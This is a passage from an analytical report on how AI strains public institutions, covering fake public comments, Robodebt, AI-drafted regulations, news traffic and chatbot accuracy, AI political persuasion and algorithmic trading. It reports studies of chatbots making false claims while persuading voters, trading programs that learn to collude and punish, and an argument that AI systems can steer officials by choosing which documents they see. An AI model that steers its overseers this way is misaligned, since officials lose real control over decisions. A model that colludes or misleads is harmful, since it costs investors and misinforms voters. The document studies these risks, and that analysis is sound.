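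The air district could only email the supposed senders and hope they replied, whereas senators in 1935 could question the telegraph manager who had handled the fake telegrams about utility companies. Canary Media reports that environmental and health groups have since pressed state and local officials to investigate.

### More comments, and more varied ones

Federal agencies receive far more comments on draft rules than they used to. Marcum and Paine found that the government's main website for draft rules published an average of about 46,000 comments a year from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. AI cannot explain most of this rise, which began long before ChatGPT and may partly reflect agencies' gradual move onto the site. A few rules that attract huge organised campaigns account for much of the total, and such campaigns are becoming more common.

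AI makes mass comment campaigns harder for agencies to process. When thousands of people send the same letter, software can group the copies so that an official reads only one. Brookings warns that more varied comments will strain these tools and could slow rulemaking further, which might suit someone who wants to block a rule. The Internal Revenue Service faced this problem after it proposed a rule on digital asset transactions in 2023. It received 44,821 comments, and some commenters said they had used AI. Officials told the Government Accountability Office that AI writes a different comment for each person even if everyone is making the same point.

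The IRS had enough staff at the time to finish the rule without much delay, but GAO found that the agency has no way to identify comments people wrote with AI and no policy for handling them.

Identifying AI text may be the wrong aim, because someone who asks a chatbot to put a real complaint into clear English is doing nothing wrong. IRS officials said that they must consider every distinct comment, whoever or whatever wrote it. The deception is claiming support from people who never gave it, which does not require AI. In August 2026 Bloomberg examined nearly 12,000 comments in favour of a rule on retirement accounts and found some in the names of dead people, according to Raw Story's *Trump's 401(k) overhaul deluged with fake MAGA fawning* (2026). Checking that senders exist would catch such comments, but it could also deter people with good reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee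 reporting a company's violations.

The government quickly fixed a simple fault in how Regulations.gov counted public comments. In July 2026 two researchers showed that anyone could inflate the number of comments displayed for a draft rule by claiming to write for up to 999,999 people. In their test, a count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a rule about research grants when the true figure was about 164,000. On 4 September the agency that runs the site removed the question that let commenters make this claim. The researchers do not know whether their work prompted the change (Marcum and Haddad, 2026, *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*).

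Most other responses are still proposals. A bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would give each agency a year to adopt a policy on computer-generated and mass comments. Some agencies are considering software to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). The California air regulator is considering checking that senders are human. In October 2026, nine years after the net neutrality consultation, the body that advises federal agencies on procedure asked the public how agencies should handle comments.

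### From officials' judgement to software

AI also affects agencies by doing officials' work, though governments automated decisions long before language models existed. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this shift in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), using student grants and traffic fines in the Netherlands as examples. At first an official dealt with each case and had some freedom to allow for unusual circumstances. Later, officials sat at screens and filled in whatever a program required. Eventually the program decided routine cases, and the remaining staff mostly designed the system, managed it or answered questions from the public. On their account, discretion passes to the people who turn the law into software, who settle thousands of cases at once without meeting any of the applicants.

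Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how badly this can go. Australia bases many fortnightly welfare benefits on what a person earned in that fortnight. From 2015 the government looked for overpayments by taking a person's annual income from tax records and dividing it by 26. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and properly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her A$26,000 over the year would make it look as if she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when she had no work, and the government would demand some of her benefits back.

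Officials had previously checked about 20,000 such discrepancies a year themselves. After the government automated the process in 2016, it sent as many as 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money, often with payslips from years earlier.

Robodebt was far simpler than advanced AI. Its central calculation was a division that anyone could do on a phone, and the mistake in it takes a few sentences to explain, yet it survived for years. Lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way was probably unlawful. Newspapers were reporting complaints by January 2017, and in March Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department neither appealed nor changed its method. The tribunal did not publish such rulings, so other people with the same problem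 were unlikely to hear about this one.

The change was finally forced by a lawsuit that Victoria Legal Aid brought on behalf of Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that her debt was unlawful. By then it had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It promised refunds in 2020, and a royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023.

The department had known about the problem all along, but few of the people it was pursuing could afford to stop it. A modern AI system that could read payslips might well have avoided this error. But if it had made a less obvious one, Amato's lawyers could not have exposed it with simple arithmetic.

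### Drafting rules with AI

Agencies now use AI for work that the designers of Robodebt could not have automated. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether a comment supports or opposes a draft rule, and that the US Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments. Contractors used to do some of this work by hand, photocopying comments, cutting them up and sorting the pieces by subject, as the law professor Cary Coglianese recalled in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026).

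In January 2026, ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to use Google's Gemini to draft regulations. A complex rule can take months or years to write, but employees said Gemini could produce a draft in minutes or even seconds. According to meeting notes quoted in Undark (2026), the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said it did not need a perfect rule or even a very good one. He said, "We want good enough," and "We're flooding the zone."

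The US Department of Transportation's rules help keep aircraft flying and stop gas pipelines from exploding, so mistakes in them could kill people. Tech Policy Press reports that officials want people to do little more than monitor exchanges between AI systems, and that staff feared their job would be "to proofread this machine product". Auto Connected Car News' *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026) reports that the department has also lost 4,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, in the Trump administration's cuts.

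In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters, and its sponsor then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to draft new laws and suggest changes to existing ones, and predicted that this would make lawmaking 70 percent faster.

That figure is a forecast, and there is little measured evidence that AI drafting makes lawmaking faster or better overall. In 2025 the US government efficiency project DOGE proposed using AI to help scrap about half of all federal regulations. According to its presentation, a large number of proposals would reach the White House for review that autumn, but they had still not appeared when the Yale Journal on Regulation discussed the plan. The delay is probably consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, since a quick draft still has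 to go through legal review and public comment, and the agency must then defend it.

Having to defend a rule in court could discourage careless drafting. Judges ask whether an agency has rationally connected its evidence to its decision. Lauren McFerran, who runs a technology institute for the trade union federation AFL-CIO, told a panel covered by Government Executive that this may be hard to show if nobody knows how an AI system reached its conclusions. An agency that saved a year by drafting with AI could then have its rule struck down.

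Litigation over cancelled humanities grants has already revealed one careless use of AI. In 2025 DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to say, in under 120 characters, whether individual grants involved diversity, equity and inclusion, which the administration was targeting. Jonathan Walter, a civil rights lawyer, warned the same panel that officials could just as easily tell an AI system to ignore every comment that mentions race. Officials could give human readers the same order, but one of them might refuse or tell a journalist.

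Outsiders can also find the software difficult to inspect. The housing department and the consumer finance regulator have used an AI tool called SweetREX to help review regulations. Contractors build much of the technology behind such systems, according to another article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, and the government's purchasing rules often favour a quick commercial deal over a thorough check of how the product works.

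### The Chancellor Trap

Governments usually promise that a person will approve whatever AI drafts. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that the person may still not be in control. The idea comes from the history of imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide but often lost power to whoever prepared their decisions.

In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister so that he could rule directly. No emperor could deal with all the reports, so secretaries began attaching a slip with a suggested reply to each one. The emperor could reject the suggestion, but then he had to work out an answer himself, so the suggestion often became the decision. Under the earlier Tang dynasty, eunuchs who carried documents to the emperor gained power without forging anything, by controlling which ones he saw first. For example, a report of famine could not influence his decision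 on a military campaign if it reached him after he had approved the campaign.

An AI system can search an agency's files, choose which documents an official sees, and write a polished recommendation. To check the recommendation properly, the official would have to go back to the files and redo much of the work, which would defeat the purpose of using AI. Under time pressure, it is easier to sign, but the official still takes the blame if the decision turns out badly.

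Niu's theory implies that countries with more digital administration should have fewer AI failures on the public record, because digital administration deals with failures before outsiders notice them. Niu then tests this in ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024, comparing a United Nations index of online government services with a database of publicly reported AI incidents. When a country's score rose by 0.1 on the index, which runs from 0 to 1, the likelihood that the database included any incident there the following year fell by about ten percentage points. In countries and years with at least one incident, the score had no clear relation to the number of incidents.

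This is weak evidence. The main result is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. A second version is, but it uses only six countries, because the other four had incidents either every year or never. The database also includes private companies' failures, and it is not obvious why better online tax forms would reduce news reports of those. Niu calls the exercise a plausibility probe and accepts that it cannot distinguish a country that hides its failures from one that prevents them.

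Niu also cites Robodebt and a Dutch scandal, in which the tax authority used an algorithm to flag families for childcare benefit fraud, as cases where harm built up with little public attention. Robodebt does not fit this description well, because people complained loudly within months of full automation and the government carried on anyway. It does fit in one respect, since the royal commission found that the cabinet had approved the scheme without learning that it needed new legislation. But officials had left that out, and no software was involved.

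The historical argument is more convincing than the test because it does not depend on failures staying secret. Niu suggests that an AI system should list the documents it found but left out and explain why, and that officials should have to consider a written counter-argument before they approve an important decision. Both would help someone with time to use them, but a hurried official might click past the counter-argument as quickly as the recommendation.

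### The risk of refusing AI

An agency could avoid these problems by keeping AI out of rulemaking, but the public could lose a lot as a result. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that a government needs both ability and legitimacy. A government with only ability is efficient but authoritarian, and one with only legitimacy is impotent. They say a government also fails the public when it declines to use a system that would clearly improve people's lives.

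When companies adopt advanced AI and public bodies do not, the work of governing can shift to unelected firms. An agency that avoided AI might also find it hard to judge the AI of the companies it regulates. People would have less reason to respect the agency's decisions if those decisions came years late.

Agencies have a better reason to use AI to read public comments than to write rules. An agency that cannot get through 40,000 comments may miss the one that reveals a dangerous mistake. Writing rules without AI mainly takes more time, and staff learn the subject by writing about it.

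Agencies can lose the skills they need for AI work while planning to use more AI. The Treasury secretary told Congress in 2025 that an AI boom would partly make up for job cuts at the IRS. FedScoop reports that the Government Accountability Office later found the IRS had cut some of the staff who supported its AI work, leaving gaps in the skills it would need.

Even a well-staffed agency may have to change how it supervises software. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from six German agencies for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. Oversight mostly meant getting permission from separate units, such as data protection, when a project began or changed. Some teams reduced a project's scope before asking for permission. One-off approval may suit a program that does the same thing every day, but an AI agent keeps taking new actions,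 far too many for a separate unit to review one by one. Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the staff who use the agents will have to do much of the supervising. Those staff often had heavy workloads and saw extra digital duties as a burden. Six interviews are too few to establish how common this is, though it is plausible in other countries too.

### Workload, errors and the way back

Large volumes of public comments have not overwhelmed federal agencies so far. An agency also has more control over its workload than a court does, because it can often choose how many rules to propose. Faster drafting would put pressure on everyone who has to respond. In GAO's sample of tax rules, the public typically had about two months to comment. If a department published ten times as many drafts, unions, charities and companies would have the same two months to read them all. Many would use AI to reply,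 and the department would use AI to sort the replies. The department could complete every legal step without any official learning anything from the public, and the Yale Journal on Regulation warns that following the procedure in this way might not achieve what the law intended.

Agencies seem worse than courts at noticing their own errors, since most of their decisions have no opposing party with a reason to check them. Outsiders found the faulty comment counter, a lawsuit exposed DOGE's use of ChatGPT, and legal aid lawyers ended Robodebt. A large industry's lawyers will look for mistakes in a rule that affects it, but often nobody will check a debt of a few hundred dollars, and Robodebt suggests that a department can leave such mistakes uncorrected for years. Agencies depend on courts to correct their errors, so overloaded courts are a concern here too.

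Most rules are fairly easy to reverse. In April 2025, for example, Congress and the president cancelled a digital asset rule that the IRS had finished only the previous December. Replacing staff who know how to write a pipeline safety rule would be harder.

Legislators could ignore their inboxes and rely more on meetings and town halls, where they can at least see who is talking. That would protect them from fake letters, but it would favour people with the time to attend or the money to hire a lobbyist.

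## Journalism and public information

Legislators who no longer trust the comments they receive can still learn about problems from the news, as can judges, regulators and voters. They can act only on harms that somebody has found, checked and made public, and journalists do much of that work. For example, the Los Angeles Times investigated the flood of comments against fees on gas furnaces, and ProPublica revealed that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft rules with AI.

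Investigative reporting is hard to pay for because most of the people who benefit from it never buy the newspaper. In *Democracy's Detectives* (2016), the economist James Hamilton studied a North Carolina paper's series about people who committed murder while on probation. The state then reformed its probation system, and Hamilton estimated that each dollar the paper spent on the series produced $287 in public benefits, including the value of lives saved.

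Gao, Lee and Murphy found in *Financing Dies in Darkness?* (2020) that American local governments paid about 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points more to borrow after a local newspaper closed. Lenders probably expected officials to be less careful with money without the paper reporting on them.

Publishers have mostly paid for reporting with advertising and subscriptions. Online, both depend on people visiting the publisher's site, but AI often answers their questions without a visit.

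### Fewer visits to news sites

The best evidence comes from an experiment on AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows with its search results. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up, and hardly anyone noticed.

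About 42 percent of searches triggered an overview. On those searches, people who saw the overview clicked on an outside website 0.38 times on average, compared with 0.61 times when the extension hid it. Overviews at the top of the page accounted for almost all of this 38 percent fall. People who saw overviews were no more satisfied with their searches than people who did not. Since most searches triggered no overview, the figures imply that clicks across all searches fell by about 16 percent.

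The experiment covered websites of every kind, and only on desktop computers. The effect also varies between sites. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compared Wikipedia articles in English with the same articles in German and French, and found that AI Overviews cut search traffic to the English articles by only about 5 percent.

Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic for publishers, reports in *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) that news sites' page views from Google Search fell 34 percent between December 2024 and December 2025. Southern (2026) reports in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers* that the yearly fall has since reached 40 percent.

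AI Overviews are unlikely to explain all of the decline in visits to news sites. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) shows that visits were already lower after early 2023 because fewer people went to the sites directly. Search traffic held up until Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024, and then both direct and search traffic declined. Some of the largest reported declines are also measured from an unusually busy month. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) shows that US visits to leading news sites fell by 30 percent from November 2024 to August 2026, but the US held a presidential election in November 2024.

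Total traffic has fallen less than search traffic. Average weekly page views across Chartbeat's network fell by 6 percent from 2024 to 2025, and more readers now arrive through emails, apps and private messages. Traffic to breaking news has grown, because Google tends to answer searches about breaking news with links to articles. MediaPost's *Search Clicks Show Major Decrease As Traffic For Top Stories Grows* cites an analysis in which publishers' breaking news traffic doubled between November 2024 and early 2026, while search clicks overall fell by 42 percent.

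Few people rely on chatbots for news so far. The Reuters Institute (2026) surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for its yearly report on digital news. The chapter *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that the share who used a chatbot for news each week rose from 7 to 10 percent in a year, but only 1 percent called it their main source. Use was three times as common in the youngest age group as in the oldest. Press Gazette notes that use was not rising in the United Kingdom or the United States. For now, AI inside ordinary search probably harms publishers more than separate chatbots do.

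### The money for reporting

When a publisher loses a visit, it loses the advertising revenue from that page and a chance to win a subscriber. Chatbots do not replace the lost visits, since they supply less than 1 percent of page views in Chartbeat's network. They also seem to draw away some of publishers' best customers. The Reuters Institute found that 18 percent of the keenest news readers used chatbots for news, compared with 7 percent of people who looked at the news once a day.

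Some publishers have already cut jobs or sold titles. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports that Business Insider laid off 21 percent of its staff after its search traffic fell by 55 percent in three years. Two of those years had passed before Google's AI Overviews appeared, so AI may account for only part of the loss. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic".

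Small publishers have suffered most. Chartbeat puts the fall in search traffic at 60 percent for small sites and 22 percent for large ones. A national newspaper has readers who go directly to its site, but a small site may depend on people who find it while searching for something else. The small site may also be the only one with a reporter at the county council. Growth in breaking news traffic does little for local reporters, who seldom cover events such as wars or earthquakes. Nor does it replace the advertising income from guides to phones or tax returns, which helped pay for reporting on corrupt officials.

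Publishers disagree about how much more search traffic they will lose. The University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports that 280 media leaders expected to lose another 43 percent within three years. The Lenfest Institute's *Everyone’s bracing for the search apocalypse. But are we all feeling fine?* (2026) suggests that many newspaper executives have already been through the worst of the decline and may even be too pessimistic.

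Like the English employment tribunals, American newspapers had lost much of their capacity before AI arrived, which left them poorly placed to absorb further losses. The Pew Research Center counted about 71,000 newsroom jobs at newspapers in 2008 and 31,000 in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. Advertisers had moved to Google, Facebook and classified sites.

### How often the answers are wrong

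If AI answers were reliable, readers might lose little in the short run by skipping the original article. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published the largest test of their reliability so far, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, then checked about 3,000 answers.

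"News Integrity in AI Assistants", a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. In 31 percent, there were serious sourcing problems, such as crediting a broadcaster with something it had not reported. Major factual errors appeared in 20 percent. Some answers named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly in sourcing.

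The broadcasters compete with these products for readers, and their own journalists did the marking, so it may have been strict. The assistants were also improving, with the share of BBC-assessed answers that had significant problems falling from 51 to 37 percent in the few months after the BBC's first test. Models have changed a great deal since mid-2025, so the figures are weak evidence of how good the best ones are today.

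A newer test suggests that errors remain common where they can do immediate harm. In October 2026, researchers for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots and AI search tools practical questions about voting in the US midterms. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of the answers were wrong or out of date. In 5.9 percent, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, skip a required step or turn up on the wrong day.

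McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reports on a nonprofit's test in which the results depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude was wrong one time in three, Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it got similar results from the ordinary website. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

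Perlman's question about baselines applies here too, because a voter without a chatbot might ask a neighbour who is wrong more often than the chatbot. But a chatbot can give the same false deadline to thousands of people, far more than a neighbour would misinform. AI search may also narrow what people see. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analysed 2.8 million search results and found that AI answers varied less than traditional results and linked to fewer highly credible sources.

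A newspaper's mistakes are also easier to catch than a chatbot's. Everyone who opens an article reads the same words, including the people it describes, and any of them can ask for a correction. A chatbot gives its answer to one person, who asked because they did not know and so may not notice a mistake. If the chatbot wrongly accuses an official of taking bribes, the official may never find out.

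### How well AI persuades

Two large studies showed in December 2025 that AI can also change people's political opinions. In one, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Science*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 AI models in experiments with nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement with a statement about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100.

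Talking to GPT-4o changed people's opinions roughly 41 percent more than reading a short message it had written, a difference of about three points. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained. Combining the most effective training and instructions moved people's opinions by about 16 points on average, and by 26 points among those who had disagreed at the start.

Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than a point to the model's persuasive effect. Telling the model to use plenty of facts and evidence worked best, but it also reduced the share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate from 78 to 62 percent. A person who faces dozens of specific claims in a few minutes can't check them all, and may reasonably take them as a sign of expertise.

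Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters during real elections (*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, *Nature*). Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect earlier research had found for campaign advertisements. The Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him.

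In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their 2025 elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. The chatbots were again much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more false claims.

### From the laboratory to the ballot box

Conversations with an AI that shift people's views in an experiment may not change how they vote in an election. A person can rate a candidate several points higher and still vote against her. Researchers also pay people to have these conversations, whereas a campaign has to find voters who want them. Outside the experiment, voters hear from the other side, forget arguments and often vote by party.

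Imagine a state with a million voters, in which 5 percent talk to a campaign's chatbot. Suppose, generously, that a four-point shift means four in every hundred change their vote, and that 40 percent of the effect lasts until polling day. The chatbot would then change 800 votes, which would matter only in a very close race.

A popular general chatbot could change more votes because it already has an audience. If 30 percent of voters discussed the election with the same chatbot, and it leaned the same way with all of them, it would change 4,800 votes on these assumptions. That would alter the gap between two candidates by nearly a percentage point. NPR tested five chatbots before the midterms and got four of them to list candidates to vote for. The test does not show that any of them favoured a party, but a lean would be hard to detect from outside because each voter has a different conversation.

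Campaigns in 2026 used AI mostly to make advertisements. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). The multiple is so large mainly because the 2024 total was small, at most about $62,000. The $187 million also includes airtime that campaigns would have bought anyway for ads with human actors.

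*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that by mid-October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 ads that campaigns had made at least partly with AI. Some used AI in place of stock footage, which doesn't mislead viewers about anything important. Others were deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that more than 70 percent of the ads did not disclose their use of AI.

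In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the AI election manipulation many people had predicted had not materialised. They had earlier examined 78 cases of AI-made political content from elections around the world and found that half involved no attempt to deceive. Much of the rest would have been cheap to produce without AI. Campaigns have since made considerable use of AI in the midterms, but nobody has shown that AI ads changed a result. Democrats won both houses of Congress although most of the ads came from the Republican side.

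So their point still holds for elections, but it is less reassuring about public information in general. A deepfake that doesn't change votes can still make people doubt genuine recordings, which helps politicians dismiss embarrassing ones. The Reuters Institute found that trust in news was at its lowest since it began measuring in 2015, though AI did not start the decline.

### Deals, lawsuits and labels

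Some publishers have sold AI companies the right to use their work. News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed a deal with OpenAI in 2024 that the Journal valued at more than $250 million over five years. The New York Times reportedly gets $20 million to $25 million a year from Amazon, which is about 1 percent of its revenue. A county weekly can't expect much from licensing if one of the world's strongest newspapers earns so little from it.

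In a later article on their experiment, Agarwal and Sen warn that licensing may favour large publishers with bargaining power and could leave others financially dependent on Google. A newspaper that depended on Google would have a reason to criticise AI companies less, as some editors in the 1920s had with the electricity companies.

Other publishers have gone to court, including The New York Times, which sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for allegedly copying millions of its articles. According to *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), publishers' suits over AI Overviews have stalled. Even a clear victory might not protect investigative reporting, because copyright covers an article's wording and not the facts in it. If a reporter spends a year proving that an official took bribes, anyone may repeat the finding in their own words.

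Newspapers faced a similar problem in the age of the telegraph. In 1918 the US Supreme Court stopped a rival agency from copying the Associated Press's fresh news, even though copyright did not cover the facts. Courts have since narrowed that protection, but the case shows that the law can reward people for gathering information as well as for writing it up.

Regulators can also influence the design of search. Google will let publishers keep their work out of its AI summaries, starting with a test in the United Kingdom, where the competition authority had pressed for this. Stronach's *Study: Google AI Overviews slash clicks by 40%* quotes a competition lawyer who complains that the rules give publishers no way to get paid. A publisher that opts out also gains little if Google still shows a summary that draws on other sites. Agarwal and Sen found that links inside the summaries produced only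 about 8 percent of clicks, and they suggest making links to sources much more prominent.

Rules on labelling are patchy. The European Union's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, with lighter duties for art and satire. The United States leaves rules on political ads largely to the states, and *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) attributes the many unlabelled ads to this patchwork of state rules. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws against election deepfakes, one because it conflicted with federal protection for online platforms and the other on free speech grounds.

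Labeling AI-written messages may not make them less persuasive. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues found that telling readers AI had written a message about public policy did not reduce its persuasiveness. Labels could still help journalists and researchers track who uses AI and for what, which they now have to work out by watching ads.

### Reporters with better tools

AI can also help a small number of reporters do more. In 2023 the New York Times trained a tool to look for bomb craters in satellite images of southern Gaza, where Israel had told civilians to move. Reporters checked the results by hand and identified more than 200 craters that matched 2,000-pound bombs. In Chicago, the Invisible Institute, a small non-profit newsroom, used machine learning to sort thousands of complaints about the police. The newsroom found dozens of complaints about missing-person cases that the official categories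 had hidden. Its series with another non-profit, City Bureau, won a Pulitzer Prize.

In both projects, AI searched more material than any newsroom could have read in full, and people then verified what it found. They also had to interview witnesses and persuade frightened people to talk, and AI does little to make either task easier. Tools for searching documents are most useful to reporters who have already obtained them.

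Without checking, AI produces more mistakes. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. A freelancer had written the list with AI for a company that supplied the paper with a special section, and nobody at the paper had checked it. About a fifth of the paper's staff had taken buyouts two months earlier. Readers spotted the invented books at once, but they probably would not have spotted an invented detail in a story about a sewage contract.

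### Stories nobody has time to pursue

Nobody counts the stories that reporters lack the time to pursue, so it is harder to tell whether workload is outgrowing capacity in journalism than in courts, which count their pending cases. The workload is certainly rising, because reporters now have to check AI-made videos, fake public comments and the claims of AI companies. Capacity is shrinking at many local papers, and AI tools help most in newsrooms with the money and staff to use them well. National outlets can probably keep up, but in much of local news the workload had outgrown capacity before AI arrived, and the loss of search traffic is widening the gap.

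Errors in published journalism are still fairly easy to notice because rivals, readers and people angry about their coverage all look for them, but errors in private AI answers mostly come to light when somebody runs a test, as the broadcasters and the election researchers did. Testers must know the right answer and have no stake in the product. These tests show that parts of the press can still examine AI and make companies respond, although Hartzog and Silbey treat the press as one of the institutions that AI destroys.

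Google or a regulator could restore many visits by changing the page, since people went back to clicking on links when Agarwal and Sen's extension hid the summaries. Rebuilding a newsroom takes much longer. A reporter who has covered a city for 20 years knows which clerk will talk and which budget line looks odd, and rarely comes back after a layoff. A county whose paper has closed may also have nobody left to report that officials have started using AI to decide who gets benefits.

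## Markets, jobs and political leverage

Markets can respond to a problem that no newspaper has reported. If a skill becomes scarce, pay for it rises and more people learn it, and a shop that overcharges loses customers to a cheaper one. When prices and competition fail, exchanges and regulators can change the rules of trading. Adaptation optimists think the Flash Crash of 2010 shows that this works even when software causes the problem.

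### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, and regained much of the loss, all in little more than half an hour. Regulators traced the start of the crash to one large sale. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, a trader protecting an existing investment in shares used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to a share index. The program sold at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Other firms' programs were rapidly buying the contracts and reselling them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell even faster.

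An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Meanwhile, some individual shares had traded at absurd prices. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices over 60 percent away from the shares' value just before the crash, according to IT Brew's *The flash crash of 2010 offers warning as AI automates* (2025).

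The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers, but they required a fall of at least 10 percent. Under the 2012 rules, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 or 13 percent, and for the rest of the day if it falls by 20 percent. Falls of 7 percent halted trading on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread.

Rules for individual shares took longer to get right, as the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) shows. Exchanges first tried pausing trading in a share when its price moved too sharply. In April 2013 they began a pilot that prevented trades outside a moving band of prices. Wild trading on 24 August 2015 exposed a flaw when some shares reopened at poor prices and promptly halted again. In November 2017 the exchanges changed how trading restarts after a halt, and the SEC made the scheme permanent in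 2019, after six extensions.

That is nine years of trial and correction, much as North would recommend given his account of adaptive institutions. Investors had some protection throughout, and regulators did not need a full explanation of the crash before they acted. American prosecutors did not charge Navinder Sarao, a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, until 2015. They accused him of placing huge fake orders that had contributed to the crash, and he pleaded guilty the next year.

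The Flash Crash was unusually easy to notice, though, because everyone could see the prices. Large trading firms also wanted a remedy, because they could lose money in the next crash. If trading programs learned to make money by competing less, the problem would be harder to notice and these firms would not want a remedy.

### Programs that learn to hold back

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market in which a few traders know what an asset is really worth. These traders can profit by buying when the asset is underpriced, but buying a lot pushes up the price they pay.

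Suppose two traders know that an asset is worth $12 more than its current price, and each unit they buy raises the price of every unit by $1. If they compete, each buys four units, the price rises by $8, and each makes $16. If each bought only three, the price would rise by $6 and each would make $18. But a trader who cheated by buying four while the other bought three would make $20 and leave the other with $15. A cartel therefore usually needs a way to punish cheats.

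Dou and colleagues simulated two traders with programs that used a simple learning method called Q-learning. Each program kept a score for every order size in every situation. It usually chose the order size with the best score, but sometimes tried another at random. The programs could not communicate, and saw only the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price. The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times, and each run continued until neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds.

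In markets with little random trading by others, the programs captured about 75 percent of the extra profit a perfect cartel would have made, which put their profits about 10 percent above the competitive level. They had learned to punish as well as to hold back. After a large unexpected price movement, both traded aggressively for about two rounds, which cost them money, but they ignored small movements. When Dou and colleagues hid the previous price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

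In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs also made extra profits, but without reacting to each other. If a large order happened to lose money, its score dropped, and the program rarely tried it again to find out whether the loss was just bad luck. The program did keep repeating lucky orders, so their scores came back down as the luck evened out. Over time, both programs drifted towards small orders. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

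Other investors lose money either way, and the price becomes less informative. In the example with the $12 asset, competing traders move the price two thirds of the way to the asset's true value, while a cartel moves it only halfway. Markets adapt through prices, so making prices less informative is a case of reflexivity through the information channel, like a chatbot's false citation reaching a court.

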